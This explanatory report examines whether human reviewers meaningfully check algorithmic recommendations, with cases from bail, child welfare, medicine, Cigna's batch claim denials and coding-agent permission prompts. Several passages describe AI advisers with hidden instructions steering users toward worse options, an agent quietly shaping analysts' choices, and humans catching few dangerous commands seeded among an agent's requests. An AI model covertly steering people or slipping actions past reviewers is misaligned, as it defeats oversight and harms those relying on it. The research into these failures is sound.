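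Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared screeners' decisions in the same county with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 9% with the screeners and would have been 20% under the tool alone, according to Lee and colleagues. We can't tell from the size of the gap whether the screeners spared Black families needless investigations or missed Black children who needed help. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the two groups' investigation rates changed only slightly after the county adopted the tool, so the screeners may mainly have stopped the tool from widening an existing gap.

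### A trial with hospital records

To find out whether a tool makes children safer, researchers need an outcome that the child welfare agency does not decide. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the agency would remove the child within two years, only for randomly chosen families. The trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers, whereas Imai's bail trial, as Grimon and Mills note, involved one judge.

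Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just met that threshold. The teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. But the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm, so the teams must have become better at choosing which children to investigate.

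The probable explanation is that the tool used the family's history but not the present allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything the tool used, but it took time. With a summary in front of them, they could think about how the new allegation compared with the past. Their notes more often contained words such as "new" and "prior", and the benefits came mostly in complicated cases, including those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

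These results show that the tool helped the workers, but they don't show whether the workers improved on the tool. The law did not allow the tool to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done. They supposed that it would select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, and assumed in its favour that no child would be worse off for missing an investigation that the workers had ordered. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the teams with the tool still did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The tool's designers had also deliberately withheld the allegation from it, and software that could read the allegation might do better.

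### Two scores for the same applicant

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still score the same person differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Lee and colleagues used predictive multiplicity to test whether admissions officers at a selective American university followed the scores they saw. They trained two models on the same kinds of information, one using a single year of past applications and the other using two. The models were about equally good at predicting admission, but they put 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. A virtual coin toss decided which model's score the officers saw.

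Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, admission was 0.42 percentage points more likely when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out effects much larger than one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an effect of one point would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The officers clearly weren't copying the score, though it may have influenced them modestly.

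Without the coin toss, the officers would have appeared to follow the software. They admitted far more applicants with high displayed scores than with low ones, because the qualities that raised an applicant's score also impressed the officers. An agency whose officers agree with most recommendations should consider this explanation before diagnosing automation bias.

The officers' independence doesn't show that their decisions were right. Officers who admitted people by lottery would have passed the same test, and so would officers who all shared a prejudice. Ignoring a score can be a mistake if it contains useful information. This one probably contained little new information, since the models predicted what the university's own officers would decide. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers ignored the score or took it seriously but disregarded small differences. The university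 had presented it as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and officers could read recommendation letters that the models never received.

Predictive multiplicity means that the recommendation an applicant gets may depend on which years of data somebody happened to use, but it can also be useful to an agency. Suppose the hardship agency has two programs that are each wrong on 1,000 of the 20,000 files, and they disagree on 1,200. Exactly one program is wrong on each of those 1,200 files, and since both make the same number of mistakes in total, each is wrong on 600. If the agency uses the first program's recommendations, half of them are wrong on these files, so h/f needs to exceed only 1 instead of 19. An officer reviewing these files who found the right answer 70% of the time would correct 420 decisions and spoil 180, a net gain of 240.

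The agency would still miss the 400 mistakes that both programs make. The disputed files may also be unusually hard for the officer to judge. In admissions, the models disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the ranking. And if the two programs disagree only because they weigh illness against savings differently, there may be no right answer.

### Advisers at Georgia State University

After admission, college advisers decide how to help students. A randomised trial at eleven universities gave some students specially trained advisers, who used software to identify students at risk. Only Georgia State University had clear gains. After six years, 7% more of its students with these advisers had graduated than of those in the control group. The programme combined software, extra attention and regular planning, so the trial can't show that the advisers' discretion caused the gains.

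In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of expertise in the advisers' records. They adapted the test that Alur and colleagues had used on emergency doctors, pairing students whose data were similar. Five of the 20 kinds of help, such as recommending a schedule, were related to later grades or enrolment in a way that the students' data could not explain. These five made up 67% of the advisers' actions, which the paper therefore calls plausibly expert.

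That figure is best read as an upper limit. It counts a kind of help in full even if advisers used special knowledge for it only occasionally. Students who ask for a schedule probably already intend to come back, so the link with enrolment may have nothing to do with the adviser. Three of the five kinds of help were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers had spotted students in trouble, or perhaps because the advice did harm. The pairing used data from the time of enrolment, so an adviser who reacted to a bad grade last term would appear to have private information, even though software could easily have used that grade.

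The advisers' notes are better evidence that advisers had information the software lacked. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser found suitable classes in buildings close together, and the student did well that term. The adviser only had to ask what was wrong and know the timetable, which did not require predicting anything better than an algorithm.

### Why the results conflict

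The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The trials by Imai and by Grimon and Mills compared people who had a tool with people who did not, while the bail study compared people who had a tool with the tool alone. Both results could occur in the same office if officials with a tool did better than officials without one but worse than the tool alone. But the judges still seem to have used their discretion less well than the child welfare workers did, and there are several possible reasons.

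| Setting | What people knew that the software did not | What the score was for | Did people improve on the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Details in the report, but rarely anything from the defendant | Recommending release or detention | About 10% of judges did |
| Child welfare, Allegheny County | The call and the correct records | Advising screeners, with approval needed to reject the highest scores | Probably, where the score was too low |
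| Child welfare, Colorado | The present allegation | Informing a team's discussion | Possibly |
| Admissions | Recommendation letters | Directing officers' attention | Nobody can say |

Private information is the explanation that best fits the pattern. The child welfare workers knew about the present allegation, which could decide a case by itself, while the bail judges mostly read a report whose main facts the algorithm had already used. But all 62 judges had the same kinds of extra details, and only a few used them well. Private information makes good overrides possible, but it can also mislead officials, as when they misjudge the importance of an out-of-state address.

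Feedback is harder to assess, because none of the studies varied it. If judges learned from the results of their decisions, those with more experience should have done better, but they didn't. There was also no sign that the tool's benefits grew during the Colorado trial. Feedback might help if institutions provided it properly, but it probably doesn't explain why child welfare workers did better than judges.

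Having a measurable outcome affects what researchers can discover more than it affects how well officials decide. Bail judges look bad partly because researchers can compare their decisions with records of missed court dates. Admissions officers might be just as inconsistent, but no experiment on their independence would reveal it. Still, overrides can look good even where researchers can check them, since the Colorado teams did well when measured against hospital records they did not control, which was also a demanding test.

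The Kentucky policy showed that incentives change how often officials depart from a recommendation, but incentives explain the bail results less well. Fear of blame could make a judge jail more people, but jailing more people doesn't explain why judges did worse than the algorithm at equal release rates. For that, they must also have jailed the wrong people. Fear might contribute to this too, if a shocking case makes some defendants seem more dangerous than they are. In Allegheny County, screeners had to ask a supervisor before rejecting the highest scores, and they still declined to investigate about a third of those families.

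How the task is divided between the person and the algorithm may also matter. In Colorado, the tool summarised the past and the workers assessed the present, whereas the bail algorithm addressed the same question as the judge. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the workers knew what went into the score, and so knew what they had to assess themselves. However, the workers had a separate part of the task because they had information that the tool lacked, so the trial cannot separate the effect of dividing the task from the effect of that extra information.

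A hardship officer who reads the doctor's letter and phones the landlord has information to add, as the call screeners did. But an officer who signs from a summary screen is working much like the bail judges, who usually decided before the defendant appeared.

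## Testing whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations

The hardship agency can't tell from its records which officers read the letters and which sign from the summary screen. To find out, it can give them some recommendations it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, and count how many they override. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) recommends this test to any executive who reports human review as a safeguard, and regards an untested review step as no more than a signature.

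### Planting errors among real files

To seed an error, the agency needs a file whose right answer is beyond dispute, such as the roofer's. The agency could leave the partner who moved out in January in the software's record, keep the landlord's letter in the file, and let the software recommend refusal. An officer then receives the file among the day's ordinary work. Officers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are tests. If the application is live, somebody must stop the decision before it goes out, in case the officer misses the error. Copies of old applications avoid that risk, though an officer who phones the landlord of an invented applicant will discover the test.

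The test needs a comparison group of officers who judge the same files without a recommendation. Suppose officers who see a wrong recommendation decide 40 of 100 files correctly, and those who see none decide 75 correctly. The wrong recommendation is then causing errors on files that officers could have judged correctly from the evidence. If the comparison group gets only 42 right, officers can't judge these files reliably even without a recommendation, and automation bias is not the main problem.

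A hundred seeded errors give a rough estimate of how often officers catch wrong recommendations. If they catch 40, the 95% confidence interval is 40% ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or roughly 30% to 50%. Four hundred errors with the same catch rate would narrow it to about 35% to 45%. Estimates for individual officers are much less precise. If 20 officers share the hundred errors equally, each sees five, and an officer who catches two could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

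The false override rate is harder to measure precisely enough. At a 5% error rate, officers break even when their catch rate is 19 times their false override rate, so a small uncertainty in the false override rate becomes one 19 times as large in the catch rate they need. If officers override 30 of 1,000 recommendations that the agency knows to be right, the true rate probably lies between 2% and 4%, and the catch rate they need lies between 38% and 76%. A measured catch rate of 30% to 50% therefore doesn't show whether they do more good than harm. Checking a sample of real overrides is a better test of that, but it can't measure how many mistakes officers let through, which seeded errors can.

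Planted wrong recommendations test reviewers well only if they resemble the software's own mistakes. In software security, testers plant flaws in code to see whether a checker finds them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio above 1 means that the checker tends to fail in the same places as the system, often because some cases are hard for everyone.

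Suppose half the agency's files are straightforward and half are hard. The software is wrong in 2% of the straightforward files and 8% of the hard ones, or 5% overall. Officers catch 60% of the errors in straightforward files and 20% of those in hard ones. If the agency splits 100 seeded errors evenly between the two groups, officers catch 30 + 10 = 40 of them. But 800 of the year's 1,000 real errors are in hard files, so officers catch 120 + 160 = 280 of the 1,000, a true catch rate of 28%. They miss 72% of real errors and 60% of seeded ones, so Ghanem's ratio is 72 ÷ 60 = 1.2.

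The agency can reduce this problem by reusing real mistakes the software made, which it knows about from appeals and audits. The test will probably still overestimate how often officers notice errors, because somebody has already noticed these ones. The agency should also spread the test out, because a hundred seeded errors in one week would make officers suspicious. Over a year, the same number would raise the error rate officers see from 5% to about 5.5%, which is too small a change to notice.

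### What an override rate can hide

Many institutions skip these tests and instead look at how often reviewers override recommendations. A low rate might mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the software is good. In each row of the following table, officers override 400 of 20,000 recommendations, or 2%.

| Situation | Software error rate | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors missed |
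|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good software, perfect officers | 2% | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, officers who catch little | 10% | 200 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Officers who override at random | 5% | 20 | 380 | 980 |

A manager who saw only the 2% figure could not tell these offices apart, but one who seeded errors would measure catch rates near 100%, 10% and 2%.

Asking the officers whether the software helps them is no better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option raised the odds that participants preferred it by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants called such an adviser helpful, or 79% if it also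 used established influence tactics. The figure for a neutral adviser was 97.5%.

### Doctors who saw wrong advice

Most tests with known answers come from medicine, where researchers can choose cases with an established diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

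| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table may exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions, which may have made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone.

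A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI predictions. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, reports that 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used recovered little of the loss. Explanations have also performed poorly in other experiments.

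Bihorac also describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. In one case, the researchers planted an error in the AI's answer. The patient was a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies that point to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve–muscle connection. The AI's answer suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that was not in the file.

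Physicians whose AI made such errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got sound advice in all six. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it was not enough. A hardship officer could find a fault like the missing muscle test by noticing that the software relies on a document nobody sent.

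The lowest catch rate comes from a September 2026 study that Ashoo (2026) discusses in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* Junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from an AI, and did no better when more was at stake for the patient. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that officers who miss small errors will catch grave ones. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a similar result from an online experiment in which 292 participants made predictions. Those who could adjust the recommendations they received were less likely to do so when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

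Part of the deference occurs whether reviewers think the advice came from a machine or a person. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse under either label. An agency's officers might therefore be misled as easily by a junior colleague's draft as by software.

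Evidence from ordinary clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which specialists received reports from a chatbot that had already questioned their patients. The researchers could not tell these specialists' notes from those of specialists without reports, and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The specialists met their patients, so they had plenty of information of their own. But the researchers planted no errors in the reports. If the reports mostly matched what a specialist would have concluded anyway, the notes would look alike whether the specialists checked the reports or simply believed them.

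### Whether it helps to judge first

If seeing a recommendation makes reviewers pay less attention to the evidence, one remedy is to have them decide before they see the recommendation. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They told 48 physicians that an AI for classifying heart sounds had been 96% accurate in validation, then gave them 40 recordings to label normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving theirs, while the others answered first and could revise after seeing it.

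The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians caught 58% of the errors there. They did worse than the AI while it worked well. Once it worked badly, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians without its help.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, the physicians who had judged first got 52% right and the others 65%. With 24 people in each group, the standard error of that gap is about 7 points, so the trial is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm. The unaided first answers of the physicians who judged first were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so many of them must have started with the right answer and then given it up. Their confidence in those first answers fell as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively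 suggest that physicians who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system came to doubt themselves instead of the system.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes. The task took place in a laboratory, and 18 of the participants were final-year medical students. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so the AI's answers may not explain the whole decline. Still, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to zero within 40 cases ought to be easy to notice. By comparison, if the hardship software's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, an officer with 1,000 files a year would see about two errors a week instead of one.

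A second trial, by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, also found no benefit from having physicians judge cases before seeing the AI's opinion. Bihorac reports that 70 American physicians averaged 85% on written cases when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance.

There are still reasons to ask reviewers for a first judgement. Without a record of physicians' first answers, Schlicker and colleagues could not have known that physicians had abandoned correct ones. An agency that kept such a record could learn the same about its officers. Making a first judgement may also help people keep their skills. Bihorac describes a study of Chinese medical students in which one AI asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, while another answered on request. A week after losing access, 24.6% of the first group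 solved a hard case, compared with 14.4% of the second. Among students who had worked without any AI, the figure was 9%, so the questions probably helped more than the absence of answers.

Warnings about particular cases have worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed the Lahore trial with another, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases, and the AI's recommendations again contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating based on the average of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

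The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. If the traffic light accounted for most of the improvement, the physicians did better mainly because they had other software to help them see where to look. That is useful as long as the other models don't share the first one's mistakes. Ghanem cites research that found language models' errors becoming more alike as the models improve, so an agency should measure how often its own models make the same mistakes before relying on one to check another.

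### Whether results correct the mistake

Reviewers who are slow to catch single errors might still learn over time that a system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who said they were doctors. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

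In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both.

The doctors' own treatment decisions had made the label look true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), but only 48% of the others. To a doctor who compared the two groups' recoveries, the AI's label would have seemed correct. To find the mistake, the doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group.

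In the second experiment, 118 doctors used a drug that did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors treated 78% of the "sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the "sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the right answer was 0 for both. Recovery rates were now the same in both groups, but because the doctors had treated about twice as many "sensitive" patients, they saw about twice as many of them recover after treatment.

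Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who know nothing about a disease have some reason to trust a classification they assume somebody has validated. They might trust it less in their own specialty. But hardship officers similarly know little about outcomes, and they get much less feedback than doctors. If software wrongly rates injured applicants as unlikely to benefit, officers will pay fewer of them, fewer will recover financially, and the rating will seem correct.

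### Choices with more than one defensible answer

The tasks in all these experiments had right answers, which many hardship cases lack. Some other experiments come closer to discretionary decisions, either because participants had to balance several aims or because the fault lay in a pattern across cases.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make imaginary decisions about bail and government loans. Risk scores improved participants' predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. When shown a score, participants deciding on loans became more cautious and approved 8.3% less aid. The score came with no instruction to care more about default and less about helping people, so participants apparently gave default more weight just because it had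 a number.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice from an AI. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above fairness. Even reviewers who put fairness first might have done no better, because a single rejection looks much the same whether or not the software is biased.

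The clearest evidence about how reviewers weigh recommendations comes from data analysts. For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, says in its summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that the study tested the assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when an AI agent does the technical work.

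The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity on the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. They worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, and faced four choices with two defensible options each. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring the crop per hectare or against operating costs. For each choice, a virtual coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the agent's hidden instructions also required it to argue honestly and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted that view.

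Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This could happen even if the agent determined only 72% of the choices. If analysts decided the other 28% independently, they would match the agent by chance on half of those, which adds the remaining 14 percentage points.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. Research experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference. The researchers suggest that agents should set out the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not help much, because the analysts readily dropped the views they already had.

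The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, again chosen at random. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend extending the service if the agent favoured it, but with 50 people that difference was not statistically significant. The agent may have influenced the result more through the four earlier choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations just from which options the agent had favoured in those choices, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. The result is plausible, though, because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, and the choice of measure and method can move an estimate above or below that threshold. Similarly, a hardship officer who has followed software's suggestions to count the brother's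 savings as available and the gambling as recent will probably refuse the application even if the software doesn't recommend refusal.

The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed any of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An agency therefore can't conclude from an officer's written reasons that the officer weighed the case independently.

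Both options were defensible, so none of the analysts made a mistake by agreeing, and some may have found a good argument convincing. But they heard a good argument for only one side. The study also has weaknesses, because the researchers registered their plan after 17 participants had started and the analysts' answers didn't affect any real farms. An agent that has worked with someone for an hour and argues its case is more persuasive than a number on a screen, which may be why university admissions officers barely responded when a coin toss changed the score they saw.

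Meanwhile, the agent made the analysts better at the parts of their work that can be checked. IT之家 reports serious method or coding flaws in 55% of analyses done without the AI and 6% of those done with it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes how 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but produced more invalid solutions, while experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. The sample is small, but it makes sense that expertise would protect people here and not in the farm study, because an expert can show that a solution is invalid but has no similar test for whether yield per hectare was the better measure.

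### Testing the weighing

Seeded errors can't measure how well officers catch mistakes in how much weight a factor is given. If a tester changed how much the roofer's gambling counted, the catch rate would measure only how often officers agreed with the tester. If a panel of senior officers set the weight instead, the rate would measure only agreement with the panel.

A few extreme recommendations are wrong however an officer weighs the factors, and officers should catch them. The agency could plant a recommendation to refuse a dying tenant because of €20 in savings, or a pair of files in which the software recommends paying the applicant who is better off on every factor and refusing the other. For the many cases between these extremes, the agency can measure how much the recommendation influences officers, which does not require a right answer.

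One way to test reviewers is to vary the recommendation at random, as the farm study did. Suppose an agency takes 800 borderline files and randomly selects half to show the officer "grant" and half to show "refuse". If officers grant 60% of the files marked "grant" and 40% of those marked "refuse", the recommendation determined the result in at least 20% of the files, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Applicants may well object to having their rent depend on chance. The agency could instead use copies of old files, or restrict the test to applications on which two equally accurate programs disagree. In those cases, the recommendation already depends on which program the agency happened to buy.

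The other way is a blind second decision, in which a second officer decides the same file without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. Blinding matters because an earlier opinion can influence a later one. In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, the order of opinions affected the AI as well as the physicians. When the AI had seen a physician's three suggested diagnoses, its own answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges the researchers examined, against 3% when it went first. Treating that agreement as confirmation would have meant counting the physician's opinion twice. Bihorac suggests that hospitals have the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's, and then look at what happens when they disagree.

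Suppose the hardship agency does this for 500 files. The reviewing officers, who saw the recommendation, agree with it in 97% of cases. The blind officers reach the same result as the software in 84%, and two blind officers agree with each other in 80%. If the two sets of officers are otherwise alike, seeing the recommendation changed at least 13% of decisions, or 2,600 a year. If these cases have best answers, and the officers and the software err independently, those rates of agreement imply that the software is right more often than the officers, so the change is probably for the better. If the cases have no best answers, in at least 2,600 cases a year the software's weights have replaced the judgement that the law gave to the officer.

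## Setting the reviewer's workload, information and authority

An officer who signs from the summary screen may be careless, or may simply have no time to do anything else. An agency should check whether the job fits into its officers' hours before it tries to make them more attentive. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs for one case at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available.

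The hardship agency in the earlier examples has twenty officers. If each has 1,500 hours a year for reviewing, they can spend 90 minutes on each of the 20,000 files. If budget cuts leave two officers, they have 2 × 1,500 × 60 = 180,000 minutes, or nine minutes per file.

An officer who reads 240 words a minute could read about 2,200 words in nine minutes. That might cover the application form and two letters, but not three months of bank statements as well. Comparing the software's fifteen values with the documents would take all nine minutes if each comparison took 36 seconds. If the officer also phoned the landlord for five minutes, only 16 seconds would remain for each comparison, leaving no time to think about the case or write down a reason.

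Suppose a proper review takes 45 minutes: 20 to read the file, 10 to compare the values, 5 for a phone call and 10 to write the decision. The agency then needs 15,000 hours a year, or ten officers. With two, it can properly review only 4,000 of its 20,000 files. Naito points out that an institution in this position either leaves some cases unreviewed or reviews each one less thoroughly, and catches fewer errors either way. If the agency still requires an officer to sign every file, the officers have to rush their reviews, even if nobody intended that.

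Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices that time matters. When a promotion cuts the hours that examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

The load can also grow. If applicants use chatbots to write longer applications, or to apply more often, V and L both rise. Naito calculates that doubling the number of reviewers offsets just 2.6 years of growth at 30% a year. At that rate, if the agency hired two more officers, the time for each file would rise to 18 minutes but fall back to nine before the end of the third year. Naito proposes capping the load that enters review and making submissions beyond the cap wait, which would be hard to defend when applicants are about to lose their homes.

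### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The denials came from a system called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours.

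Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives said that processing one such denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to deny them. The cost of a real review had protected patients, even those whose claims no doctor looked at, until doctors began signing denials in batches. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so its doctors would hear about few of their mistakes. One patient, himself a physician, needed seven months and an outside reviewer to overturn the refusal of a $350 blood test.

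Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment.

A congressional inquiry followed, as ProPublica reported, and so did a class action in California. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected Cigna's argument that a medical director still made each decision. The judge reasoned that a plan that promises a decision by a medical director plainly does not allow an algorithm to decide while the director merely "pushes the button". The judge also accepted the plaintiffs' allegation that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm. Courts assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so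 the ruling does not establish what happened. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides were still questioning witnesses and expected to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2025, under which only a qualified health professional may make the final decision on medical necessity. Four more states passed laws in 2025. Arizona's, according to the American Medical Association, requires the medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws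 passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more, passed in 2026. None of the laws that the Kansas department summarises appears to set a minimum review time, so an insurer could still give a qualified doctor only a few seconds for each review.

### Approval fatigue in a coding tool

Programmers who use AI agents face a similar stream of requests. Claude Code, the agent from the farm study, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. After many requests, users may stop paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue.

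Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test with seeded errors. Paid testers did coding work in a practice environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

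The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click quickly get through more requests and would be overrepresented among those who reached fifty. The figures also come from Anthropic, which published them to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Still, such a low catch rate for plainly dangerous commands gives little reason for optimism about subtler ones.

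Anthropic also found that its real users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans, but they evidently do read plans and form a view. A plan shows them what the agent is trying to do and is easy to change early on. When users see only a single command, they have little basis for disagreeing, and refusing it holds up the work.

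This suggests that an agency should think carefully about what it shows an officer as one item. If the hardship officer has to confirm income, then household, then debts, each with its own button, the officer will probably soon be clicking through fifteen buttons a file. One proposed decision, shown with its supporting facts and their source documents, is closer to a plan. So is a group of ten similar applications side by side, where an officer might notice that the software paid nine injured applicants and refused the tenth.

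Larger items don't guarantee better review, though. Cigna's doctors approved denials in large batches that gave them nothing to read. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will then do, but the agent may act differently. An officer can make the same mistake by approving a sensible-looking summary that leaves out the doctor's letter.

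A reviewer can recognize a dangerous command as an error because its text is on the screen and programmers broadly agree that deleting a company's database is bad. A hardship officer who looks for an outdated household record has a similar but slower task, because the evidence is in a letter rather than in the request. Software could probably do much of this checking too, by comparing each value with the documents and reporting mismatches.

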